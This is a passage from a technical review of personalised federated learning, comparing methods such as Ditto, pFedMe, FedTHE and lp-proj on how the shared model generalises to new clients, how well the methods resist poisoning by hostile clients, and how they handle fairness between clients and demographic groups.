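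Accuracy among clients left out of training also tended to have a longer tail at the low end. The model can therefore be much less accurate for a few new clients even when the mean gap is one point, which matters for performance uniformity as well as robustness.

One reason for caution is that Yuan and colleagues assume that participating and new clients come from the same population. That is reasonable for one phone user among millions, but much less so for a hospital in a country where no hospital took part. Another is that many researchers simulate clients by giving each a different mixture of classes from one standard dataset. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the digits, the participation gap nearly disappeared, although the clients' class mixtures differed more than those of real writers. Real writers also form each digit differently, and this kind of simulation removes that difference.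 Theorists have been slow to study the participation gap. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most existing analyses of generalisation concentrate on the out-of-sample gap.

### Whether personalisation changes the shared model

The argument so far has not involved personalisation. EXAM and the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments were all single global models. Supporting the conjecture as Ding and colleagues put it would require evidence that personalised training produces a better shared model than ordinary training on the same clients.

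In Ditto, personalisation can't make the shared model more robust, because the personal models never reach the server. With the same random choices, the shared model would be identical after every round if the clients skipped personalisation. Any robustness it has comes from the variety of clients or from the way the server combines their updates.

In pFedMe the personal models do influence the shared one, and a short calculation shows how. Take a single parameter, and suppose client $k$'s loss is $\frac{h_k}{2}(\theta-\theta_k)^2$, where $h_k$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the client's ideal value $\theta_k$. Once the client has chosen its best personal parameter, its remaining penalised loss as a function of the shared parameter $w$ is

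$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\lambda h_k}{\lambda+h_k}\,(w-\theta_k)^2.$$

The shared parameter is thus an average of the $\theta_k$ with weights $\lambda h_k/(\lambda+h_k)$, whereas ordinary training uses weights $h_k$. Suppose there are ten clients with equal amounts of data, nine with $h_k=1$ and one with $h_k=9$. Ordinary training gives the steep client half the total weight, while pFedMe with $\lambda=1$ gives it a sixth. Ding and colleagues seem to have this effect in mind.

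But if all clients have equally steep losses, the weights are equal and the shared parameter is the plain mean, with or without personalisation. A client whose ideal value is far from everyone else's therefore has just as much influence on the shared parameter as it would without personalisation. Neural networks don't have losses this simple, so personalisation may help them more than the example suggests. Still, the example shows that feedback from personal models doesn't automatically reduce the influence of unusual clients.

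Partial sharing can also make the shared layers worse. In FedRep, each client trains the shared layers with its own head attached. Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* that this lets a client with an unbalanced mix of classes pass its imbalance into the shared features. A new client in FedRep also lacks a complete model until it trains its own head.

A direct test would compare the shared parameters from pFedMe and from federated averaging on clients that took part in neither training run. The experiments on distribution shift instead mostly measure how well the clients' own models perform under it.

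### Personalised models on unfamiliar data

Personalisation usually makes a model worse on other clients' data. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a paper on human activity recognition, the global model scored 0.81 on a test set drawn from all clients. The personalised models scored above 0.8 on their own clients' data but only 0.55 to 0.7 on the common test set.

In *Profit*, Collins, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured the same trade-off in a large language model. They kept the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model fixed and trained only a soft prompt, ten vectors placed before the input. First, 3,520 clients trained a shared prompt on language tasks such as translation and question answering. Then 32 new clients, with types of task not seen in training, each adapted the prompt to 256 examples of their own. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the output matches a reference answer on a scale from 0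 to 1.

With a high learning rate, the adapted prompts reached a mean score of 0.32 on their own clients' tasks within ten passes over the data, but their score on all 32 clients' tasks fell to 0.15. At a much lower rate, they needed 64 passes to reach 0.32, but their score on all clients' tasks never fell below 0.19. Slower training thus preserved more general ability but took more computing. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found in their image experiments that lower learning rates didn't prevent the loss. The damage was also uneven between clients, as the worst scores on the common test set dropped a good deal while the best hardly moved.

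Two cheap remedies softened the trade-off in *Profit*. One is a penalty for moving away from the shared prompt, as in Ditto. The other is to take a weighted average of the shared and adapted prompts after training. The squared-distance example suggests why this works. Let a client use a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on its own ideal parameters and $1-\alpha$ on the population mean. Its expected loss is

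$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}(1-\alpha)^2\ \text{on its own data,}\qquad \frac{\tau^2}{2}(1+\alpha^2)\ \text{on another client's.}$$

At $\alpha=0.3$, the client has removed about half of the loss on its own data and added only 9% to its loss on others' data. At $\alpha=1$, it has removed all of the loss on its own data but doubled its loss on others' data.

Other clients' data are only one kind of unfamiliar data, and for other kinds the result can reverse. Jiang and Lin (2022), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes, among clients so that most of each client's images came from a few classes. They tested the models on each client's own images, on the same images with noise, blur or fog added, on newly collected images with the client's usual mix of classes, and on other clients' images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

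| Model | Own images | Corrupted | Newly collected | Other clients' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global (federated averaging) | 64.3 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| FedRep | 88.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 26.7 |
| Ditto | 86.6 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 22.5 |
| FedTHE | 89.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 57.1 |

On corrupted images, the fine-tuned models beat the global model by almost 29 points. Corruption also reduced their accuracy less, by 7 points rather than 12. By this measure personalisation made the clients' models more robust, but much of the advantage probably comes from their having learned which classes to expect. If nearly all of a client's pictures show cats or trucks, a model that has learned this can classify a foggy picture correctly when a model choosing among ten classes can't. When Jiang and Lin gave clients more similar mixtures of classes, the lead on corrupted images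 shrank to about 9 points.

The same knowledge lowers accuracy when the classes change. On other clients' images, fine-tuning cut accuracy by half, and Ditto did even worse. The better model for a client therefore depends on how often it will meet such images. The accuracy figures imply that the fine-tuned model is the better choice until about 43% of a client's inputs resemble those of other clients. With the more similar mixtures, this break-even point falls to about 28%, because fine-tuning improves accuracy on clients' own images by less. Ditto has no break-even point with these mixtures, since its accuracy on clients' own images (71.1%) was below the global model's (73.2%).

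A client doesn't have to choose one model for every input. Collins, Wu and colleagues worked out what would happen if an all-knowing selector picked the better of the shared and adapted prompts each time, and found that scores would rise on both the client's own tasks and everyone's. FedTHE, Jiang and Lin's method, approximates such a selector without knowing the right answers. Each client has a global head and a personal head on top of the same features, and combines their outputs as

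$$\hat y=e\,\hat y_{\text{global}}+(1-e)\,\hat y_{\text{personal}}.$$

For every input, FedTHE chooses the weight $e$ between 0 and 1 by two criteria. The first favours a confident prediction, and the second favours the global head when the input's features are closer to the average over all clients than to the client's own average. With the first criterion alone, accuracy on clients' own images fell to 71.4%, because a personal head can be confident but wrong about classes that were rare in its training data. With both criteria, and more weight on the second when the heads disagree, FedTHE kept its accuracy on clients' own images and recovered most of the accuracy lost on other clients' images.

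The recovery was only partial, and on some shifts every method did poorly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, none of the seven methods that Jiang and Lin compared reached 9% accuracy. Lin and colleagues also object that methods like FedTHE depend on clues in the incoming data that may be misleading when the source of the data or the mix of classes changes.

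Their own proposal settles the balance before the model goes into use. The features stay shared, and each client adapts only its picture of what a typical member of each class looks like. For class $c$, client $k$ moves from the shared average $\mu_c$ towards its own average $\mu_c^{(k)}$ according to how many examples $n$ of the class it has:

$$\tilde\mu_c^{(k)}=\mu_c+\frac{n}{n+m_0}\big(\mu_c^{(k)}-\mu_c\big),$$

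where $m_0$ is a constant. With no examples the client keeps the shared average, and with many it relies mostly on its own. This is the borrowing that helped the small cohort in the example of the two means, applied class by class. On FedRS, a set of satellite and aerial images with naturally different clients, Lin and colleagues report gains over the best competing methods of 2.15% in local accuracy and 3.30% in accuracy over all classes.

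They also explain how a local test can hide the problem. When the clients' class mixtures were made more extreme, three recent personalisation methods became more accurate on local test data but less accurate on a test set with equal numbers of every class. Local accuracy can rise because each client has fewer classes to tell apart, while the model forgets the rest. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, likewise criticise the field for judging personalised models only by their average accuracy on clients' own data, and evaluate methods on both local performance and out-of-distribution generalisation.

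Lin and colleagues add a measure that brings robustness close to performance uniformity. They score each client by the lowest of three accuracies: on its own data, on classes it rarely sees and on classes it has never seen. They then look at the clients with the lowest scores. On FedRS, their method raised the scores of the worst clients by 4.61% over the best competitor. A client can have high accuracy on its own test data and still score very low on this measure, a weakness that would show only when its data changed.

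## The case that personalisation removes the conflict between fairness and robustness

A shared model has to serve honest clients with unusual data and withstand hostile clients with corrupt data, and the server often can't tell them apart. In the Ditto paper (2021), Li and colleagues argue that this puts uniform performance across clients in conflict with resistance to poisoning. They trace the conflict to differences between clients' data. If all honest clients had similar data, the server could treat anything unusual as suspect. Because honest clients' data varies, Li and colleagues propose giving each client its own model. They support this with a theorem and experiments, neither of which Ding and colleagues provide for their conjecture.

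### One model for honest and hostile outliers

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, and a client whose ideal value is $\theta$ has a loss of $\frac12(w-\theta)^2$. The updates from 80 clients indicate an ideal value of 0, and those from the other 20 indicate 1. If the 20 are honest, uniform performance requires $w=0.5$, which gives every client a loss of 0.125. If they are attackers imitating honest clients, the best value is $w=0$, which gives every honest client a loss of zero. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates must choose the same $w$. Choosing 0.5 lets attackers harm the 80 honest clients, while choosing 0 leaves 20 honest clients with a loss of 0.5 each.

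Methods designed for fairness lean towards the first answer. One of them is TERM, short for tilted empirical risk minimisation, which *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced. Three of the four researchers behind Ditto had also worked on TERM. Applied to clients, the objective set out in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) is

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{tF_k(w)}\Big).$$

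As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average loss. For larger $t$, client $k$ influences training in proportion to $e^{tF_k(w)}$, so clients with high losses count for more. Say there are ten clients and ten classes. Eight clients have a loss of 0.5, an honest client with unusual data has a loss of 1.5, and a client with random labels has a loss of 2.3, which is what a model gets by giving every class the same probability. With $t=1$, the unusual client's share of the influence rises from 10% to 16%, but the client with random labels goes from 10% to 36%. The random-label client's loss also stays high unless the model memorises the wrong labels.

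Li and colleagues tested this on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, divided among 500 clients with five classes each. Without attackers, TERM with $t=1$ had a mean accuracy of 90.9%, almost the same as federated averaging (91.1%), and its accuracy varied slightly less between clients. When 20% of the clients had random labels, TERM's accuracy on honest clients fell to 75.1%, while federated averaging reached 89.7%. TERM's accuracy also varied more between honest clients, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 8 for federated averaging. Larger values of $t$ lowered TERM's accuracy further.

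Many defences against poisoning, including the median and Krum, favour updates that resemble the others. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. *Fairis* (2026) points out that such rules rely on malicious updates being outliers. Honest updates can be outliers too, and then these rules do damage even when nobody attacks. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters sorted by writer, Li and colleagues measured 80.4% accuracy for federated averaging, 73.3% for the median and 71.7% for Krum, all without attackers. The standard deviation was 11 points for federated averaging, 14 for the median and 16 for Krum. In a version with only five classes per client, federated averaging reached 72.0%, Krum 45.7% and the median 7.9%.

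Gentler defences do less harm. Clipping, which shrinks large updates instead of discarding them, matched federated averaging on clean FEMNIST data. When 20% of the clients had random labels, clipping was more accurate than federated averaging (79.1% against 77.3%), with the same spread. So the conflict can be slight when the attack is weak. But clipping's accuracy fell to 6% when 15% of the clients sent malicious updates scaled up to dominate the average.

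Some researchers are still trying to achieve both goals with one model. *FairMean* (2026) reports a test on Fashion MNIST in which three of ten clients had systematically swapped labels. Compared with q-FFL, the reweighting method described earlier, its method raised the worst honest client's accuracy from 56.2% to 60.9% and lowered the standard deviation from 9.6 to 8.7 points. Resisting poisoned labels while allowing for honest differences between clients is the hardest problem, and the paper leaves it to future work.

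### How Ditto uses what the client knows

The server in the example can't tell whether the 20 clients are honest, but a client knows which data are its own. A member of the honest cohort can therefore move its model towards 1 whatever the server decides, and a client in the majority can stay near 0. Ditto lets each client make this correction by adding the penalty familiar from pFedMe, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k-w^*\|^2$, to the loss of its personal model $v_k$. Here $w^*$ is the best global model by the ordinary objective. The clients don't wait for $w^*$. They train both models in the same rounds:

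1. The server sends the current global model $w_t$ to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client trains a copy of $w_t$ on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. It also takes several training steps on its personal model, $v_k\leftarrow v_k-\eta\big(\nabla F_k(v_k)+\lambda(v_k-w_t)\big)$. The first term lowers the loss on its own data, and the second pulls the personal model towards the global one.
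4. It sends the server only the change in its copy of the global model, and stores $v_k$ until the server next selects it.
5. The server averages the changes and applies them to the global model.

Clients send exactly what they would send in federated averaging, so Ditto adds no communication, though each client must store and train a second model. The server can also replace the average in step 5 with a robust rule. Li and colleagues prove that, when the losses are strongly convex, the personal models converge at the same rate as the global one.

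An attacker can reach an honest client's personal model only through the pull in step 3. With a single parameter and squared loss, the personal model settles at

$$v_k=\frac{\hat\theta_k+\lambda w}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the client's own estimate. With $\lambda=0.1$, an attack that shifts the global parameter by 1 shifts the personal one by 0.09. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more protection, but the client also learns less from honest clients.

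The client could instead wait for the finished global model and then fine-tune it. Li and colleagues think training the global and personal models together works better under strong attacks, because the personal model can learn from the global one while it may still be good, before the attackers corrupt it. Stopping the global training early would have a similar effect, but it is hard to know when to stop if some clients' reports are corrupt. The results only partly support their view. With 20% of clients trying to replace the model, Ditto reached 88.8% on the five-class version of FEMNIST and plain fine-tuning reached 75.1%. On the ordinary version, fine-tuning did about as well as Ditto at its best fixed $\lambda$ (65.5% against 65.0%).

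### The best penalty weight

Li and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for the estimation of a mean. Each of $K$ clients has $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The honest clients' true means have variance $\tau^2$ around a common centre. There are $K_a$ attackers, whose means have the same centre but a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. The best penalty weight is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\dfrac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}{K(K-1)}}.$$

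With $K=100$, $\sigma^2/n=0.4$, $\tau^2=1$ and no attackers, $\lambda^*=0.4$, so a client puts 29% of the weight on the global estimate. Suppose instead that 20 of the clients are attackers with $\tau_a^2=100$, so their means are typically ten times as far from the centre as those of honest clients. The second term in the denominator becomes $\frac{20\times 99}{100\times 99}=0.2$, and $\lambda^*$ falls to $0.4/1.2=1/3$, so the client still puts 25% of the weight on the global estimate.

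This attack is mild because the attackers' errors centre on the true mean, so those that pull the average up mostly cancel those that pull it down. The first two columns of the table give an honest client's expected squared error in this model. The third gives it for attackers who are just as far from the centre but all 10 units above it.

| Method | No attackers | 20 scattered attackers | 20 attackers on one side |
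|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Global | 0.994 | 1.192 | 4.992 |
| Ditto, λ = 0.4 | 0.287 | 0.303 | 0.613 |
| Ditto, λ = 1/3 | 0.289 | 0.301 | 0.539 |
| Ditto, λ = 0.08 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.371 |

A client that failed to notice scattered attackers and kept $\lambda=0.4$ would lose almost nothing. If the attackers agree on a direction, however, Ditto does worse than training alone at both 0.4 and the formula's 1/3. The best value is then about 0.08, and even that loses most of the benefit of collaboration. Guarantees against attackers who can send anything need a different analysis.

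The theorem shows that a single $\lambda$ gives honest clients both the lowest average error and the most uniform errors, with or without attackers. In this model, an honest client's estimation error is normally distributed with mean zero and a variance $s$ that depends on $\lambda$. The squared error then has mean $s$ and variance $2s^2$, so lowering its mean also lowers its spread. Robustness is the same mean measured with attackers present. Li and colleagues extend the result to a class of linear regression problems, but neural networks have no such fixed link between mean and spread.

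The spread in the theorem also includes luck, since some clients happen to draw misleading observations. When errors are averaged over that luck, local-only training is perfectly uniform, because a client that trains alone has an expected error of 0.40 wherever its true mean lies. With Ditto at $\lambda=0.4$ and no attackers, the expected error is 0.21 for a client exactly at the centre and 0.93 for one three standard deviations away. Clients more than about 1.55 standard deviations from the centre, roughly 12% of them, would do better alone. The fairest $\lambda$ under the theorem therefore still leaves the most unusual clients worse off than local training would, and these are the clients that a uniformity standard is usually meant to protect.

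### Ditto under attack

Li and colleagues compared Ditto with other methods on image, text and vehicle-sensor data under three kinds of attack. In label poisoning, hostile clients train on wrong labels. In the second attack, they send random parameters, and in the third, model replacement, they scale up malicious updates to dominate the average. Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks for later work. The table gives mean accuracy on honest clients in per cent, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets.

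| Method | Fashion MNIST, no attack | 20% label poisoning | 50% model replacement | FEMNIST, no attack | 20% label poisoning | 20% model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 91.1 (8) | 89.7 (8) | 27.5 (12) | 80.4 (11) | 77.3 (11) | 36.4 (13) |
| TERM, t = 1 | 90.9 (7) | 75.1 (12) | 13.1 (16) | 80.9 (11) | 63.6 (15) | 29.9 (11) |
| Local-only | 87.6 (10) | 87.4 (10) | 87.6 (11) | 62.8 (15) | 62.0 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
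| Ditto | 94.3 (6) | 94.4 (7) | 87.3 (11) | 83.4 (9) | 80.2 (10) | 61.3 (13) |

(For federated averaging in the last column, the paper prints 36.4% in three tables and 31.4% in a fourth.)

Ditto is the most accurate of the four methods, and its accuracy varies least across clients, both without attackers and under label poisoning. This is the best evidence that personalisation can ease the conflict, because TERM, the method designed for fairness, loses 16 or 17 points of accuracy under the same poisoning. Li and colleagues report that Ditto is about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust method, averaged over all datasets and attacks. On clean data, they report that it is 5 points more accurate than TERM, with about 10% less variance across clients.

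Under model replacement, Ditto loses its lead over local-only training. With half of the Fashion MNIST clients hostile, the two are about equal (87.3% and 87.6%), and with a fifth of the FEMNIST clients hostile, local-only training is slightly ahead (62.0% and 61.3%). At that point the global model is of little use, and clients do best to ignore it. Any method that lets clients fall back on their own data can withstand the attack in this way. Their accuracy then depends on how much data they have, which is why honest clients still reach 87% on Fashion MNIST but only about 62% on FEMNIST.

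Robust aggregation also beat Ditto by a wide margin on CelebA, a dataset in which each client holds photographs of one celebrity and the model answers a yes-or-no question about each picture. With 20% of clients attempting model replacement, the median reached 87.0% accuracy, Ditto 68.9% and local-only training 69.0%. On StackOverflow, where the task is to predict tags for questions, the median got almost nothing right even without attackers, while Ditto reached about 32% and local-only training 31%. Ditto's average lead of 6 points therefore averages over very different results, and most of its lead over the shared models on StackOverflow came from the clients' own data.

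Combining personalisation with robust aggregation often works better than either alone. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients attempting model replacement, clipping reached 79.5%, Ditto 69.1% and Ditto with clipping 81.3%. At 15%, clipping alone collapsed, but the combination reached 70.7%, against 66.4% for Ditto alone. Robust aggregation keeps the global model useful, and the personal model limits the damage when aggregation fails. On CelebA, though, adding multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, raised Ditto to only 71.3%, while the median alone had reached 87.0% in the same test.

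These results also depend on choosing $\lambda$ well. Li and colleagues assume that each client can tell whether an attack is strong, meaning any model replacement, or any other attack by more than half of the clients. A client with enough validation data chooses $\lambda$ from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under a strong attack, and from 0.1, 1 and 2 when there is no strong attack (with somewhat different values on some datasets). A client with very little validation data uses 0.1 or 1. Accuracy can fall substantially if $\lambda$ is too large or too small. With half of the Fashion MNIST clients attempting model replacement, accuracy was 87.3% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 74.0% at $\lambda=1$. With 20% label poisoning on CelebA, it was 71.6% at 0.1 and 82.0% at 1.

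The $\lambda$ values that clients chose for themselves usually did almost as well as the best fixed $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues found using validation data from honest clients only. One of the larger shortfalls was in the FEMNIST test where Ditto narrowly lost to local-only training. Ditto scored 61.3%, but the best fixed $\lambda$ would have given 65.0%, enough to beat local-only training. A real client could not find that value the same way, because it would need to know which other clients were honest.

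Other personalisation methods can help as well as Ditto. With half of the clients' labels poisoned, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on CelebA from 53.8% to 72.1%, the same as Ditto. Per-FedAvg, which trains a shared model so that one further training step adapts it well to a client, did better, with 75.6%. But on FEMNIST, Per-FedAvg reached only 60.4%, far below the 72.7% of federated averaging, while fine-tuning reached 73.4% and Ditto 76.7%. A personalised method can therefore be less robust than one without personalisation.

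### Sharing less, and solving more precisely

The attackers in the one-sided example do so much harm because Ditto's pull grows with distance. If they drive the global model far enough away, even a small $\lambda$ drags the personal models after it. Lin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning towards Communication Efficiency, Robustness and Fairness*, change both what the clients share and how the penalty grows. In their method, lp-proj, the clients agree on a fixed random matrix $P$ that compresses a model's parameters into a much shorter list of numbers, often less than a hundredth as long. The server keeps only a short reference list $u$, and client $k$ minimises

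$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{p}\|Pv_k-u\|_p^p.$$

With $p=2$, the pull towards each entry of $u$ grows with the distance, as in Ditto. With $p=1$, it is equally strong at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by pushing $u$ further away. The compression also leaves most of the personal model free of any pull. If the list had no entries, the clients would train alone.

The experiments suggest that the constant pull matters more than the compression. On the image set CIFAR, hostile clients reversed the sign of their updates and rescaled them. When more than 20% of clients did this, lp-proj with $p=1$, a global model trained with Krum, and an older method called RSA still produced a working model, but Ditto and lp-proj with $p=2$ did not. At 80%, only lp-proj with $p=1$ and RSA reached the desired accuracy. Like lp-proj with $p=1$, RSA penalises distance in a way that limits the pull, but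 it doesn't compress the model.

Without attackers, lp-proj was about as fair as Ditto. On CIFAR, lp-proj with $p=1$ had the highest accuracy (79.2%) and tied for the lowest variance (a standard deviation of about 10 points). On EMNIST, another set of handwritten characters, Ditto had the same variance as lp-proj with $p=2$ and was slightly more accurate (90.9% against 90.7%). These figures make every method look slightly better than it is, because Lin, Han and colleagues used each method's best test accuracy from any round after the twentieth.

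They also prove, for linear regression, that lp-proj has a lower expected variance of test losses across clients than Ditto or pFedMe at every value of $\lambda$. Its variance is of the order of $d_{\text{sub}}^2$, where $d_{\text{sub}}$ is the length of the shared list, compared with $d^2$ for a full model with $d$ parameters. By the same reasoning, sharing nothing would give the most uniform losses of all, as local-only training does in the example of the means once chance is averaged out. The result therefore favours sharing less, and is little help in judging whether clients gain from sharing at all.

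In *On ADMM in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues propose FLAME, which keeps pFedMe's penalty but solves the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Each client holds a personal model, a local copy of the global model, and a record of how far that copy has differed from the server's version over past rounds. FLAME updates the three in turn, and the record helps to correct the next update. Zhu and colleagues prove that on a class of linear problems FLAME's test losses are more uniform than those of Ditto and pFedMe, and also lower under attack if the settings meet certain conditions. Two of the three attacks in the proof use random messages centred on zero, which again largely cancel out.

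In tests without attackers, FLAME's personalised models had on average 51.5% less variance in test loss than those of the other methods, and its global models had 47.7% less. These reductions are about 30% and 28% in standard deviation. Since the global models improved almost as much as the personalised ones, much of the gain seems to come from the better solver and not from personalisation. The comparison with Ditto under attack is uneven because Zhu and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 for all the personalised methods, even with 80% of the clients hostile, whereas Li and colleagues would use 0.2 or less in that situation.

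Their study is more useful for showing when a client should prefer a personalised model. On CIFAR-10, when each client had pictures from only two classes, FLAME's personalised models reached 85.3% accuracy and its global model 43.7%. When the clients differed only in how many pictures they had, the global model did better, with 45.0% against 41.1%. It was also slightly better when some clients' pictures were noisier than others', and on handwriting sorted by writer. Zhu and colleagues therefore use whichever of the two models is more accurate. When half the clients had few classes and the other half had different amounts of data, choosing between the models in this way gave 66.3% accuracy, against 64.3% with personalised models alone.

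### Higher accuracy that isn't always more even

Most of these tests show that personalisation raises average accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee gains for the clients who need them. Divi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning*, surveyed 12 personalisation methods and found that only one of the papers had analysed fairness between users. They then tested four methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and three ways of dividing the data. Every method improved accuracy for every client, but the spread of accuracy hardly changed. In the first division, pFedMe raised the mean from 45% to 69% and the standard deviation from 5.1 to 6.7 points. The client with the lowest accuracy under federated averaging (35.8%) was still the lowest under pFedMe (59.9%), and the gap between the best and worst clients grew from 15.5 to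 21.8 points.

Divi and colleagues measure fairness by how evenly clients improve on the better of their global and local-only models. By this standard, too, the most accurate method was not always the fairest. In the second division, PersFL, a method by some of the same researchers, had the highest mean accuracy (59.6%), but pFedMe was almost as accurate (59.2%) and spread its gains more evenly. However, equal improvement is a different goal from performance uniformity. If clients with accuracies of 90% and 60% both gain five points, they are still 30 points apart, and narrowing that gap requires helping the second client more.

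More recently, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared Ditto with federated averaging across 11 combinations of dataset and number of clients, all without attackers. Ditto had a higher mean accuracy in all 11, but a smaller standard deviation in only three. Ditto does better on Jain's index, reported earlier, because the index measures the spread relative to the mean. The figures are clearest for the two medical datasets, for which they also list the worst client's accuracy. Kvasir's endoscopy images are divided among five simulated hospitals, and FedISIC's skin images come from six real centres. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

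| Method | Kvasir, mean | Spread | Worst client | FedISIC, mean | Spread | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 92.2 | 7.2 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 17.2 | 41.1 |
| Federated averaging | 86.0 | 2.3 | 82.2 | 64.7 | 15.7 | 48.5 |
| Ditto | 92.4 | 7.2 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 15.7 | 52.2 |
| FedRep | 92.7 | 6.5 | 82.9 | 64.4 | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| IFCA | 82.1 | 21.9 | 40.2 | 53.6 | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| FedFew | 92.8 | 6.1 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 14.6 | 55.4 |

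On Kvasir, Ditto raised the mean by more than six points, but the worst hospital scored 1.5 points lower than under federated averaging, and Ditto barely improved on local-only training. On FedISIC, it raised the worst centre by 3.7 points without changing the spread. IFCA did much worse on both. Its spread was larger than federated averaging's in seven of the 11 combinations and smaller in four, so sorting clients into groups made accuracy more uneven in most of these tests. The medical datasets have only five or six clients, though, so one badly assigned hospital can account for most of the difference.

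FedFew, Guo and colleagues' own method, had the highest accuracy for the worst client on both medical datasets. It trains three server models, and each client uses the one that fits it best. During training, clients don't commit to one model as they do in IFCA, but learn from all three in proportion to how well each fits. For $J$ models $w_1,\dots,w_J$, the server minimises

$$\mu\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-F_k(w_j)/\mu}\Big)^{-1},$$

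where $\mu$ is a smoothing constant. A client that none of the models fits well has a small inner sum, and so a large influence on training. That helps an honest client with unusual data. But with only one model the inner sum is $e^{-F_k(w)/\mu}$, and the objective becomes TERM with $t=1/\mu$, apart from a constant. A client with random labels fits none of the models either, so FedFew could give it the same extra influence that cost TERM 16 points on Fashion MNIST. Extra server models don't remove this risk, because the corrupted client's loss can stay high on all of them.

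## The case that fairness between groups needs a constraint of its own

The Ditto experiments measured the accuracy of each client's model. As with the ten banks earlier, accuracy can be equal at every client while a fairness gap remains between men and women. Without a constraint, personalisation narrows the gap on some data and widens it on others, so some researchers build group fairness into training, either by limiting the gap or by penalising it.

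Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, work out when fairness between clients also gives fairness between groups. Suppose training minimises the highest loss of any client. With a suitable kind of loss, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the clients' losses for some set of weights $\lambda_k$. Those weights imply a weight for each demographic group $s$,

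$$\mu_s=\sum_k\lambda_k\,P(s\mid k),$$

where $P(s\mid k)$ is the group's share of client $k$'s data. If women make up half of every client's data, they get a weight of 50% whatever the clients' weights are. If they make up 20% at one client and 80% at another, their weight can lie anywhere in between. It can never reach 90%, even if women are so badly served that the fairest model for the two groups would need it. The two kinds of fairness are certain to agree when each group has a client to itself. The result assumes that members of a group have similar data at every client.

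In experiments with 40 clients, a method that protects the worst-served client matched one that protects the worst-served group only when each client held data from a single group. Papadaki and colleagues used somewhat artificial groups, though. They treated each class of picture as a group in the image sets, and grouped people in the census data by sex and income, which the model had to predict. The experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how large the difference is for real demographic groups.

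### Fair at every client, unfair overall

Group fairness can also hold locally, within each client, but fail globally, across all clients. Take two banks with 100 applicants each. The first has 80 men and 20 women and approves 60% of each group. The second has 20 men and 80 women and approves 20% of each group. Together, they approve 52% of men and 28% of women.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
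|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Client 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Each bank satisfies demographic parity, yet the approval rate over both banks is 24 points higher for men. When two clients are both locally fair, the global gap is the product of two differences:

$$\big|P(\text{client 1}\mid\text{man})-P(\text{client 1}\mid\text{woman})\big|\times|\text{rate}_1-\text{rate}_2|=0.6\times0.4=0.24.$$

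The gap disappears if men and women are split between the two clients in the same proportions, or if both clients approve applicants at the same rate. Personalisation doesn't change where people bank, but it gives each client more freedom to set its own approval rate.

Whether the 24-point gap is unjust depends on why the rates differ. If 60% of the first bank's applicants and 20% of the second's would repay, with no difference between men and women at either bank, perfect predictions would produce these same approval rates and no gap in equalised odds.

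When models make mistakes, equalised odds can also hold at each hospital but fail across the network. Suppose one hospital has 80 men and 20 women with an illness, and another has 20 men and 80 women. If the first hospital's model detects 90% of cases in both sexes and the second's detects 70%, the network detects 86% of cases in men and 74% in women. Performance uniformity would close this gap by making the two hospitals' detection rates equal, but only because each hospital's model already detects cases equally well in men and women.

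Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, argue that a hospital network needs both global and local group fairness, because the network has a legal duty to everyone it serves and each hospital must also be fair to its own patients. Neither kind guarantees the other, as *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) points out, and that paper proposes a method that addresses both together.

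### Three kinds of disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give a formal account of when the two gaps agree. They measure unfairness by mutual information, which is how much a decision $\hat Y$ reveals about a person's group $S$, in bits:

$$I(S;\hat Y)=\sum_{s,y}P(s,y)\log_2\frac{P(s,y)}{P(s)P(y)}.$$

Global disparity, $I(S;\hat Y)$, is the mutual information between the sensitive attribute $S$ and the decision $\hat Y$. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds across all clients taken together. Local disparity, $I(S;\hat Y\mid k)$, is the same quantity conditional on which client $k$ made the decision, averaged over clients. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at every client.

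Each of the two is a sum of two parts, and they share one of them:

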